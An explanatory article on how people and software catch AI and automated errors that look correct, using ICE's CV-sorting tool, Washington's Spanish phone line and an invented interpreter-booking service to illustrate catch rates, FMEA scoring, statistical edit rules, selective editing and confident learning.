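# How people check AI outputs for errors that look correct

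## Wrong outputs that look correct

In human review of AI outputs, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an automated system produces before anyone acts on it. Public agencies and companies use AI systems for large numbers of small decisions, such as which training course a recruit takes, which language a caller hears or which number goes into which field of a form. Each of these outputs is an *assignment* that links one thing to another. A wrong assignment delivered with no warning and no failed check is a *silent error*, which people find only if they look for it or if someone complains later.

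### Recruits on the short course

In the autumn of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people who have no right to remain, was rushing to hire thousands of officers. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of training online, and everyone else spent eight weeks at an academy in Georgia. ICE used an AI tool to identify the experienced recruits from their CVs.

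NBC News reported in January 2026, citing two unnamed officials, that an AI tool had sorted many ICE applicants wrongly. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* retells the account. The tool classified most of the new applicants as former police, though many had never worked for a police force. It put every applicant whose CV contained the word "officer" on the online training track, including people who had been some other kind of officer and people who had written that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

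The tool gave each applicant one of two labels, and neither looked unusual. "Experienced" looks the same beside the name of a police sergeant as it does beside the name of someone who hopes to become an officer one day. Telling them apart required reading their CVs, which ICE was using the tool to avoid.

Other factors probably helped the error go unnoticed. Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* reports that ICE officials often cited their recruits' police experience when defending the hiring surge. A list full of former police may therefore have looked like good news. The recruits also had little reason to object. A newcomer assigned an online course at home may not have known that he belonged at the eight-week academy, though a real sergeant sent there by mistake would have complained.

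Nor was the course likely to expose him. CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* gives figures from a December 2026 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Between August 2025 and July 2026, 3,516 recruits graduated from the online programme, which allowed unlimited attempts at its exams. One recruit took an exam 32 times over three days before passing. Over half of the recruits on this track finished in less than a week, as Mother Jones' *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (2026) adds, and at least five finished in under two hours. An exam that people can retake until they pass is a poor way to discover who lacks the experience that the course takes for granted. (The 3,516 is the size of the whole track. CBS News does not mention the CV tool, and the figure is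 no count of misplaced recruits.)

Someone at ICE noticed the error in mid-autumn, but the officials' account, as reported by The Independent, leaves out who noticed it and how. Staff then checked new hires' CVs by hand, and the agency had to bring misplaced recruits back to the academy. The officials did not know how many people had received the wrong training, and it was unclear how many of those had already gone out to make arrests.

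The officials said that field offices train new officers further before sending them onto the street, so the affected recruits had probably received some of the training they missed. But Police1's *Internal DHS audit finds expedited training during ICE hiring surge* reports that the inspector general found 84% of field offices did not properly carry out the on-the-job training programme, and some offered none. If that is the training the officials meant, many recruits would have gone without it.

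The evidence for the sorting error is thin. It comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to one outlet, and the department did not immediately answer The Independent's request for comment. *Incident 1343* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only the NBC and Independent articles, so it adds no new evidence. The error is plausible, though, because people make the same mistake when they search documents for a keyword.

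### Callers who chose Spanish

The second case is much better documented, because anyone with a phone could check it. The Washington State Department of Licensing, which issues driver's licences, has a phone line with a self-service option in ten languages. Attanasio (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English*, that for months callers who pressed 2 for Spanish had heard an AI voice speaking English in a strong Spanish accent. Only the numbers were in Spanish, so the voice told one reporter that the wait would be less than "tres" minutes.

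Associated Press journalists reproduced the effect with Polly, Amazon's text-to-speech service, by selecting Lucia, a voice that mimics Castilian Spanish. A speech synthesiser reads out whatever text it receives, and their test suggests that the phone system correctly selected a Spanish voice but then gave it an English sentence. That would also explain the numbers, since a Spanish voice reads the digit 3 as "tres".

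The call connected, a voice played, and the sentence was grammatical. But the sentence did not match the caller's choice, and a log of answered calls would have looked normal.

A Washington resident, Maya Edwards, and her Mexican husband noticed the problem. He is bilingual and had picked Spanish because the wait for an English-speaking agent was long. According to *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (Carrillo-Casas, 2026), Edwards posted a video of the call on TikTok on 29 July 2025, but hardly anyone watched it. In February 2026 she called again, heard the same voice and reposted the video, which got close to two million views. Local reporters then called the line and confirmed the problem. Later that day the department added a recorded message acknowledging a problem, but an Associated Press reporter could still hear the accented English on 26 February, almost seven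 months after the first video.

The error was obvious to anybody who chose Spanish and listened for ten seconds, but it was "silent" in the sense that the system raised no alarm. The callers most affected were also badly placed to report it. Carrillo-Casas cites an estimate by the Migration Policy Institute that about 263,000 Spanish speakers in Washington, 38.5% of them, speak limited English. A caller who cannot follow the message may well hang up without learning that the fault was the department's. According to Lenzi, in *Spanish option malfunctions on DOL phone line, plays accented English instead*, the department had also designed the menu to answer general questions outside business hours. The fewest staff are around to take a complaint at those times.

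The extent of the fault is less certain. Carrillo-Casas describes reporters who found that the other language options were also in English, while the Associated Press tried some of them and heard no other accented voices. Both accounts can be true, since the options could have been in English without an accent, and the department's statement referred to "some self-service options" in English.

Washington's Department of Licensing traced the fault in its phone system to a configuration change that its own staff had made. KIRO 7's *WA Dept. of Licensing responds to Spanish accent ‘glitch’* reports that the change came during an expansion of the self-service options. Many people had assumed that a badly supervised AI system was to blame, as StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system* notes. The department apologised, withdrew the language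 options while it investigated and began testing every language. Later calls confirmed that the Spanish option worked. StateScoop asked the state's information technology bureau why no human had caught the error before the system went live, and got no immediate answer.

The dispute over whether a model or an employee was to blame matters less to someone designing a check, because the caller hears the same wrong answer in both cases. One test call in each language, made by someone who speaks it, would have exposed the fault.

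### Counting the errors that get through

The tool mislabelled applicants in bulk, and the phone line gave the same wrong answers call after call, so comparing even a handful of outputs with the CVs or the callers' choices would probably have revealed the errors. Checking is harder when most outputs are right and the wrong ones are scattered among them.

Suppose a service books interpreters for hospitals, courts and schools. Each request names a client, a language, a time and a place. An AI system reads the request, searches the profiles of the service's interpreters and assigns one of them. It makes 10,000 assignments a week, of which 100 are wrong.

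Some of the 100 wrong assignments occur because the interpreter does not speak the requested language. For example, a request correctly lists Cantonese, but the system books a man who speaks only Mandarin, perhaps because his profile says "Chinese". Others occur because someone recorded the client's language incorrectly. If a receptionist enters Mandarin for a Cantonese speaker, the system books a qualified Mandarin interpreter. In both cases the client and interpreter cannot understand each other, but on the booking screen the assignment looks exactly like the 9,900 correct ones.

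A *source record* is the evidence someone can check an output against. The interpreter's certificates would be enough to check for the first kind of mistake. They don't help with the second kind, because the interpreter does speak the language on the form, so the checker needs the client's own statement.

The *reviewer* is the person who accepts, corrects or rejects an assignment before it takes effect. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong when they reach a given check, which for the booking service is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The *catch rate* is the share of those wrong outputs that the check stops. If the service's reviewers stop 80 of the 100, their catch rate is 80%, and a wrong booking that a hurried reviewer waves through unread counts against them as much as one that she studied and misjudged. An *escaped error* is a wrong output that gets past every check and takes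 effect. The number of escaped errors follows directly:

**escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of wrong outputs, and the last term is the share of those that no check catches. If there are several checks, the catch rate is for all of them combined. The booking service therefore has 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 failed appointments a week, or 1,040 a year. Without any check, it would have 5,200 a year.

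The number of errors that escape review is proportional to one minus the catch rate, so a small increase in an already high catch rate can remove a large share of them. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the escaped errors, from 20 a week to 10, and raising it from 90% to 95% halves them again. Halving the system's error rate while reviewers still catch 80% of errors also reduces escaped errors from 20 a week to 10.

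That last calculation assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors. The formula holds for any week in which someone knows the three quantities, but it does not predict how one of them will respond to a change in another. Human reviewers are prone to automation bias (following the machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence themselves) and to complacency (checking less than the errors warrant, usually after a long run of correct outputs). A more accurate system can therefore lead to worse checking. If the booking system's error rate fell to 0.5% and the catch rate fell to 60% as a result, 20 errors a week would escape, as before.

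The formula also leaves out *false alarms*, which are correct outputs that a check stops or a reviewer changes. With 9,900 correct bookings a week, a 2% false alarm rate would stop 198 of them. Together with the 80 real errors, that makes 278 stopped bookings, of which only 29% are wrong. Most of the false alarms only waste time. But if a reviewer replaces the right interpreter with the wrong one, that new error belongs in the count of failed appointments, even though the AI system didn't cause it.

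The invented service assumes 100 wrong bookings, but a real manager does not know that number. If her reviewers corrected 80 bookings this week, they could have missed 20 out of 100 errors or 320 out of 400. ICE's officials were in a similar position when they could not say how many recruits had received the wrong training.

### Valid format and fluent wording

When a manager lacks those numbers, it is tempting to judge outputs by how they look. A property of an output is evidence of correctness only if it turns up more often among correct outputs than among wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For a valid format it reads:

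$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{valid})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Before review, the odds that a booking is correct are 9,900 to 100, or 99 to 1. Suppose that every booking, right or wrong, has a recognised language code, an interpreter who exists and a free time slot. Correct and incorrect bookings are then equally likely to look valid, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds after review are still 99 to 1. A reviewer who accepts a booking after checking only that the fields are filled in properly has learned nothing about whether it is correct.

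Format checks can still help. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 wrong bookings contained an impossible language code. Software could reject those 30, which would improve the odds that a remaining booking is correct to 9,900 to 70, or about 141 to 1. Checking the format again would not improve the odds further, because the other 70 errors have a valid format. Similarly, no rule about permitted values could have caught a wrong ICE label, because both possible values were valid.

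Fluent wording is harder to disregard because a person who writes a clear, specific letter about a case has usually read the file. A language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, can produce such a letter with or without the information in the file. For example, the booking service's system might write to a client: "Your Mandarin interpreter, Ms Chen, will meet you at 10.15 at the main entrance." The message would read just as well if the client spoke Cantonese, and the details about the time and entrance, which may be accurate, make all of it seem checked. To find out whether the message is right, someone has to ask the client which language she speaks.

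## Listing the possible errors and the evidence that would reveal them

When setting up a review, it is better to begin by listing the ways an output could be wrong and, beside each one, the evidence that would reveal it. Managers often begin by asking who will do the review, but without the list they may pay someone to check material that doesn't show the error.

### Six ways a booking can be wrong

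The invented interpreter-booking service can go wrong in at least six ways, and most of them have counterparts in other systems that make assignments.

The system may put *a right value in the wrong slot*. For example, a hospital's request gives two addresses, one for the clinic and one for the accounts office, and the system sends the interpreter to the accounts office. Both addresses are real, so checking that the address exists would not catch the mistake. The reviewer can catch it by opening the original request, but if she doesn't, the client misses an appointment.

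The AI may pick *the wrong person or record*. Two clients are called Maria Santos, and one speaks Portuguese while the other speaks Tagalog. The reviewer can tell them apart by the date of birth on the request, if the screen also shows the date of birth in the client's file. This error is worse than a missed appointment because a stranger receives a confirmation letter about someone else's hospital visit.

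A third kind of error is *a wrong category caused by a misread rule*, as when the system takes "Chinese" in a profile to include Cantonese. ICE's tool made a similar mistake with the word "officer". The reviewer can catch this error by looking up the interpreter's certificates. Each error she misses means one lost appointment, but a misread rule produces the same error every time it applies, so checking one certificate can lead her to dozens of bad bookings.

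*Out-of-date input* is harder to spot. Suppose an interpreter phones to say she will be on leave, but nobody updates her calendar and the system books her for a client. A reviewer who checks the booking against the same calendar will find no error. Only asking the interpreter would reveal it, and if nobody does, the client will be left without an interpreter.

Another possible error is *wrong input, faithfully processed*, as when the receptionist entered Mandarin for a Cantonese speaker. This error wastes an appointment, and the reviewer's screen doesn't show what the client said.

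Finally, *something may be missing that should be there*. A note in the request warns the service not to send the client's violent ex-husband, who is one of its interpreters. The system books him because he matches on language, time and distance. The reviewer could read the note if she opened the request, but nothing on the booking screen gives her a reason to, so she misses an error that could get someone hurt.

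Some bookings fit two of these descriptions, but it isn't worth arguing over which label to use, because the goal is to find the source record.

### Inputs that are wrong before the system reads them

Suppose that 500 of the week's requests say Mandarin, and that 10 of those are for people who speak Cantonese. If the reviewer sees only the request and the booking, the 10 look exactly like the other 490. Telling her to be more careful won't help. If she stops one Mandarin booking in ten on a hunch, she will on average stop one of the 10 errors and 49 correct bookings. In symbols:

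$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{wrong input}) = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{right input})$$

Her catch rate for this error equals her false alarm rate, and she can't raise one without raising the other. With more information, she can catch the error more often than she raises a false alarm. If the client was born in Hong Kong, that would be weak evidence that they speak Cantonese, but perhaps enough to justify a phone call, which would settle the question.

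Hospital records give some idea of how common such inputs are. In *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, Ford, Bodley and colleagues (2025) checked the language field at three community hospitals in Toronto, where staff must ask about language at registration. In June and July 2024, one investigator went room to room asking each patient, "What is your preferred language for health care communication?" If a patient could not answer, he asked whoever made decisions for them. He got 323 answers.

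The record matched the answer for 278 patients, or 86%. But of the 124 who preferred a language other than English, only 86, or 69%, had that recorded. The other 38 had English on file. Only seven patients had the opposite error, with another language on file when they preferred English.

For a booking service, those 38 patients are a worse problem than a wrong language code. Hospital staff who believe a patient prefers English may never request an interpreter, which would leave no booking for a reviewer to check. The study probably also understates the errors, because its accuracy figures compare only "English" with "not English". A record that listed Mandarin for a Cantonese speaker would have counted as correct.

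The figures vary widely between hospitals. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier audit of two other Toronto hospitals, where the records at one identified 81% of patients who preferred a language other than English and the records at the other identified 12%. *Ascertaining the Francophone population in Ontario*, which linked health databases to the survey answers of 27,111 people, reports a figure of about 75% for French speakers.

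Some reported accuracy figures are much higher. In New Brunswick, 96.7% of acute-care patients in 2023 said that their hospital had properly identified their preferred language on arrival, according to NBHC's *Acute care patients who reported that their preferred language was properly identified*. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) found a perfect match between recorded and reported language at a hospital in central New York State. But the survey was in English, and all 117 respondents chose English. A clerk who entered "English" for every patient without asking would have scored 100% in that sample and 62% in Toronto, without identifying anyone who needed an interpreter. Accuracy among patients who prefer another language is therefore the more useful figure.

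Even a client's own statement of their main language can be wrong. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events*, a study of Californian hospital records, raises the possibility that some patients who are less comfortable in English still report it as their main language, perhaps because they fear discrimination. The study does not test this explanation, but the possibility is a reason to consider who asks the question and how.

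### Hazards that the system leaves out

A reviewer may miss an omission even with all the evidence in front of her, because she may not think to look for what is absent. Medical AI systems make many such errors. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

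The researchers could count omissions because physicians had already listed the possible actions for each case (4,249 in all) and specialists had rated them. Someone reading only the AI's advice would have had nothing to compare it with. A booking reviewer also needs a list, but it can be short: any person to avoid, any request for a woman, and any need for sign language.

The list should record wrong items separately from missing ones. *Beyond Omission* (2026) describes a test in which a user's files had unfamiliar extensions and would not open. Answering in Bengali, Qwen, a Chinese language model, did not tell the user to disconnect the computer from the network and gave advice that could destroy evidence, though it got both points right in English. A count of omissions alone would have included only the missing step.

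Sometimes the instructions cause the omission. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) constructed 64 written descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing the lung. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they mentioned the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models still completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a doctor would usually have received a report that looked finished.

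One could object that the models were only following instructions. Shin accepts this and compares them to people who are told to count basketball passes and fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The models could report the finding when given the open instruction, so whoever wrote the narrow one can remedy the problem by widening it.

Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under the nodule instruction, though only nine of its answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, even when told to report nothing else. Shin also gave GPT-4o-mini's reports to a second model and asked it what they had left out. The second model found all 24 omissions and raised false alerts on three of 24 scans with no second hazard.

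A single author invented these cases, and language models judged the answers, so the percentages may not carry over to real work. The booking service could easily repeat the comparison on its own system. It could run a few hundred old requests twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an added request to report anything else that matters, and see how the answers differ.

### Scoring the list

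A team that works through its process this way may list dozens of possible errors and not know where to start. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is an engineering method for ranking them. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the idea dates from 1949 and spread from the US military to the car industry and later to hospitals.

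People who know different parts of the process map its steps and list how each could fail, why, and with what effect. They then give each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures the harm if the failure happens, and frequency measures how often it happens. Detectability runs in the direction that newcomers don't expect: 1 means that the existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that they will almost certainly miss it. The product is the *risk priority number*:

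**risk priority number = severity × frequency × detectability**

Here is how the invented booking service might score its six errors.

| What goes wrong | Evidence that would reveal it | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's language wrong on the request | Client's own statement | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Interpreter's calendar out of date | The interpreter | 5 | 7 | 8 | 280 |
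| "Chinese" taken to include Cantonese | Interpreter's certificates | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Warning about the ex-husband ignored | Notes in the request | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Another client's record used | Date of birth | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| Interpreter sent to the accounts office | Original request | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |

The top two rows are useful because they list errors that the service can't fix by studying the bookings. It would have to ask the client and the interpreter to confirm. But the error that could get someone hurt is listed fourth, below the error involving interpreters who are on holiday.

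The problem comes from multiplying the scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores are ordinal, so they give an order without fixing the distances between the ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Small changes in a score also have uneven effects on the product. One more point of severity adds 80 to the first row of the table, while raising the ex-husband's severity from 9 to 10 adds only 14.

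Very different failures can also have the same product. Quality Digest gives the example of two failures that both score 240. One could kill a customer but rarely gets past inspection, and the other is a minor annoyance that inspection almost never catches. Older manuals therefore required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. A handbook that American and German car industry bodies published in 2019 replaces the product with a table that gives most weight to severity, then frequency, then detectability. With scores of 10, 2 and 7, the ignored warning would get the handbook's highest priority.

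Under the same handbook, human inspection can score no better than 6 for detectability. The booking service gave its reviewers better scores than that in three rows. Raising those scores to 6 brings the rows' products to 240, 168 and 150, and the ignored warning drops to last place. The scores now reflect human checking more realistically, but the ranking is worse, which is a good reason to read the severity column first and treat the product as a rough guide at most.

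Colleagues may disagree most about detectability scores. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detectability scores to 44% of the failures. The physicists generally thought errors were harder to detect. The study suggests that the physicists, who had designed many of the department's checks, had a better idea of what those checks covered.

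A bigger weakness is that nobody scores failures missing from the list. Shebl and colleagues compared three years of incident reports with the lists of two English hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, which the teams had overlooked even though they had listed many ways to give a drug wrongly.

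In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) report that teams of three to six people at a Finnish children's hospital needed two to four hours to analyse each process. They completed eight of 19 proposed analyses, and seven of the others did not happen because staff had no time. The booking service could spend part of its first meeting reading old complaints, which would reveal some failures its own staff would not think of. It should also phone some clients whose files say "English", since a patient who never got an interpreter may not know there was anyone to complain to.

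## Automatic checks to run before a person looks

Some of the errors on the list contradict a record the service already holds. Software can find those before anyone reads a booking, and it can make the same comparison 10,000 times a week for almost nothing. National statistical offices have long checked survey returns this way, using rules called *edits*. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011), in *The editing of statistical data*, distinguish hard edits, which every valid record must satisfy, from soft edits, which pick out values that are unlikely but possible. A hard edit can require a company's total costs to equal the sum of its separate costs, since at least one number must be wrong if they differ. A soft edit can flag turnover per employee that is more than ten times last year's, which could be an error or the result of a very good year.

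### Rules and agreement between fields

Hard rules are the easiest checks to start with. The invented booking service needs at least two: the interpreter must list the requested language and must be free at that hour. These rules would catch the Mandarin speaker booked for a Cantonese request, and any double booking. They would still pass a booking that matches an incorrect record, such as an outdated calendar.

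A hard rule has no numerical limit, but someone has to decide which record it reads and what counts as a match. If the rule reads the interpreter's profile and accepts "Chinese" for Cantonese, it repeats the booking system's mistake. It should read the certificates and require the exact language. It should also fail a blank field, or an interpreter with no certificates on file would pass. A few correct bookings will fail too, for instance when nobody has entered an interpreter's new certificate yet.

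The next step is to compare fields that ought to agree. Comparing the date of birth on the request with the one in the client's file would distinguish the two clients called Maria Santos. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used checks of this kind on an archive of scanned documents in which annotators had marked and labeled private details. Their software compared the marked text with its label and flagged mismatches, such as a "telephone number" without digits or a "religion" that looked like a date. It would not have caught a real telephone number attributed to the wrong person.

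This check needs a limit on how much the output and the file can disagree. Dates of birth should match exactly, but a rule that stops every output that says "Maria dos Santos" when the file says "Maria Santos" will mostly waste time.

A failed comparison also doesn't show which field is wrong. Statistical offices often use software that changes as few values as possible to make the record satisfy every rule, a principle that Fellegi and Holt published in 1976. That would be risky for bookings. Suppose the request is for Mandarin, the interpreter speaks Mandarin and the client's file lists Cantonese. The software would change the file, which may be the only correct one of the three. The service should stop the booking and ask the client.

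Omissions are hard to write rules for. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025) report in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* that the Bank of Spain can easily program checks for demographic inconsistencies in its survey of household finances, but that omitted items are much harder to cover exhaustively. The booking service has the same problem with the warning about the violent ex-husband. A rule can check the interpreter's name against a field listing people to avoid, but it can't reliably check it against a sentence in the notes. The service could add that field to its request form and, until then, have a person check every booking that has a note.

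### Unusual values and changes since last time

Range and outlier tests flag unusual values. A nine-hour appointment can reveal a mistyped duration, and a three-hour journey for an interpreter can reveal a hospital in the wrong city. The tests miss wrong values that are also common, so they would pass a booking wrongly marked as Mandarin, one of the service's most common languages. An error that occurs often enough also changes which values the tests treat as usual.

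People can choose the limit by trying several on past bookings whose outcomes are known. Suppose a limit of 60 minutes' travel would have stopped 300 bookings a week, nine of them wrong, and a limit of 90 minutes would have stopped 90, seven of them wrong. The stricter limit catches two more errors a week but stops 210 more bookings. If each stop takes someone two minutes to check, the extra checks take seven hours, or three and a half hours per additional error, which might be better spent phoning clients.

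*A Generic Tool to Assess Impact of Changing Edit Rules* describes software for making this kind of choice and applies it to a large British business survey. For a proposed change to the rules, the software calculates how often records would fail and how many of the failures would be false alarms. It also estimates what share of the errors would get through and how far they would bias the results. The last two figures matter because relaxing a rule can reduce false alarms but also let more errors through.

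Comparison with the previous period checks a request against the client's own history rather than other clients'. If a client had a Cantonese interpreter in March and the request in June says Mandarin, one of the two is probably wrong. This is among the few automatic checks that can catch a receptionist's mistake, because it uses a record made on another day. It doesn't work for new clients, though, and it misses a mistake that was already in the March record. The comparison should therefore use the last booking that a client or interpreter confirmed. Any change in a category such as language should stop the booking. For numbers, the service needs a threshold ratio, like the statisticians' factor of ten, which it can choose the same way as the travel limit.

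### Tests on totals

NBC News reported that the wrong label in ICE's data was also the most common one. A range test or an outlier test would therefore have missed the error, which was visible only in the total count for that label.

Before publishing a table, statistical offices compare its figures with those in earlier publications, and look into individual records only if a figure seems odd, as de Waal and colleagues explain. ICE could have done the same with the share of recruits marked "experienced". If a share *p* of applicants normally has some attribute, the number who have it in a batch of *n* should usually lie within

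$$np \pm 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

Suppose that 20% of earlier recruits had been police officers and that the tool sorted a batch of 500. The expected number is 100, give or take 27. If the tool marked 300, either the tool had changed or something else had, such as a recruitment drive that attracted more police officers. To find out, someone would have to read a random 20 of the CVs marked "experienced". If half the labels were wrong, the chance that all 20 were correct would be about one in a million. An agency with no earlier figures could estimate the expected share by sorting 100 CVs by hand before switching the tool on.

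Totals are much worse for finding scattered errors. If the booking service normally gets 300 requests for Cantonese among its 10,000 each week, the formula's normal range is 249 to 351. Recording ten Cantonese speakers as Mandarin speakers would lower the count to 290, well within that range. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, and an error present since the first week never shows up as a change. To detect an error like that, the service would need an outside figure, such as the number of Cantonese speakers in the local census.

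The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but real ones don't. A clinic may book ten appointments at once, for example, so it is safer to base the limits on how much the count has varied in past weeks.

### Using the service as a client would

All of these checks use the service's own records, and the records of Washington's phone line probably wouldn't have shown the accented English. In an end-to-end test, someone instead makes a request as a client would and examines the response. Associated Press journalists needed only one call to hear the fault.

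Test calls catch faults in the connections between parts that each work properly, such as an English sentence being sent to a Spanish voice. They miss faults that affect only some clients, unless the tester resembles one of those clients. A good result in one language is also weak evidence that the others work, so the department would have needed to test every option after each configuration change, and perhaps once a month in between.

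Part of this can run without a person. *Language identification* software estimates a text's language from its words and letter sequences. The phone system could run it on every message just before the voice reads it out, and compare the result with the caller's choice of language. An English sentence sent to a Spanish voice would have failed this check on the first call. The software should be run on the text rather than the recording, since a heavy accent might mislead software that analyzes speech. It also needs whole messages, because a name or a single "tres" is too short to judge.

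A correct Spanish sentence with the wrong waiting time would pass. So would some errors that matter a great deal to the booking service, such as booking a Mandarin interpreter for a Cantonese speaker. Formal written Chinese is largely the same for speakers of both, so a confirmation letter in Chinese would pass with either interpreter.

### Selective editing

Soft rules can stop more records than anyone has time to read. Statistical offices have met this problem for decades, because checking and correcting data can take up to 20% of their production resources, according to Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*. Their answer is *selective editing*, which sends a record to a person only if an error in it would noticeably change the published figures. As de Waal and colleagues define it, each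 value gets a score:

**score = influence × risk**

Risk is how suspicious the value looks, and influence is how much it contributes to the published total. People examine the records above a threshold, and software deals with the rest. Statistics Lithuania used a more specific version for the turnover of service companies, which *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* describes:

**score = difference between reported and predicted value × sample weight × suspicion**

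The sample weight is the number of companies that each company in the survey stands for. Suppose a café reports a turnover of €90,000 where the office expected €30,000. It stands for ten similar cafés, and the office puts the suspicion at 0.9, so its score is 60,000 × 10 × 0.9 = 540,000. A supermarket chain reports €58 million where the office expected €50 million. It stands only for itself, and the suspicion is 0.3, so its score is 8,000,000 × 1 × 0.3 = 2,400,000. With a threshold of one million, a person checks only the supermarket's figure, even though the café's is much more likely to be wrong.

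That makes sense for producing a national total. It makes less sense for booking appointments, because a client with the wrong interpreter isn't helped by the other 9,999 bookings being correct. De Waal and colleagues say the method is less useful for surveys of individuals, who all have a similar influence on the result. A booking service could keep the multiplication but replace influence with the harm the error would do.

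Spain's statistical office has tried a version for categories, in which the score is the sample weight times the probability that the value is wrong. Barragán and colleagues describe a pilot on a health survey that checked each respondent's social class, which was derived from their occupation. They trained a model on old questionnaires for which the office had kept both the original and corrected answers. The model estimated the probability of error from details such as age, education and type of employment. Each time clerks finished a batch, the team added the corrections to the training data for the next one.

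To choose the threshold, staff first checked 5,000 questionnaires without skipping any. About the first half of the ranked questionnaires contained about 75% of the wrong ones, whereas checking half in random order would have found about 50%. Clerks who read only the top half would still have missed about a quarter of the wrong questionnaires. The office completed the editing later, when it examined the totals.

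A model trained on old corrections also learns to miss the errors that the original reviewers missed. Forteza and García-Uribe trained a model to predict which households the Bank of Spain would need to phone again because of serious errors or omissions. The bank's editors had marked 1,380 of 6,429 households for a second call in the 2017 survey, but only 746 of 6,323 in 2020. Different teams had edited the two surveys, which the researchers acknowledge makes the training data less reliable. Some of the fall may come from differences between the editors rather than in the answers. If the booking service trains a model on its past corrections, the training data will include every error its reviewers missed as an example of a correct booking.

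### Confident learning

*Confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a way to find wrong labels in data sets for training and testing models. It needs no past corrections. The method is to train a model on the existing labels, including the wrong ones, and then look for items where the model gives a different label a high probability.

The booking service could use it on the language field by training a model to predict the language on a request from everything else in the file, such as the client's place of birth and earlier bookings. The model must not have trained on the requests it predicts, since it might have memorised them. For example, the service could split the requests into five parts and predict the language for each part with a model trained on the other four.

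The next step sets a threshold for each language. If $X_j$ is the set of requests labelled with language $j$, and $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to language $j$ for request $x$, the threshold is the average

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) explains that an item counts towards another label if its probability for that label exceeds the label's threshold. If it exceeds several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those labels. Counting the items whose likely label differs from the given one gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

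If the threshold is 0.8 for Mandarin and 0.6 for Cantonese, a request labelled Mandarin would count as a probable error if the model gave 0.7 for Cantonese and 0.2 for Mandarin. It would not count if the model gave 0.5 for Cantonese and 0.4 for Mandarin, although a simpler rule that flags every disagreement between label and prediction would include it.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on sets of labelled images, some with labels that people had got wrong and some with labels that the researchers had altered at random. Given one wrong label and one right label, the method ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 96.7% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the set.

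It did far worse on the scanned documents that Larson and Leach examined. These come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and have labels such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". A review of all 400,000 pages gave the authors something to compare the method with. In the 40,000 pages set aside for testing, the review found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. The authors then ran confident learning with eleven different models:

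| | Confident learning | Flagging every disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wrong labels found | 10.5–22.8% | 23.5–38.4% |
| Share of flags that were right | 39.7–57.1% | 38.3–53.3% |

Confident learning also greatly underestimated the share of wrong labels in the archive, putting it at only 2.0% to 6.0%.

Most likely, the models had learned the mistakes. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the review relabelled, 3,253 were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" will tend to label similar memos the same way, so its output will match the wrong label. This would also explain why the model that best reproduced the archive's labels found the smallest share of the wrong ones.

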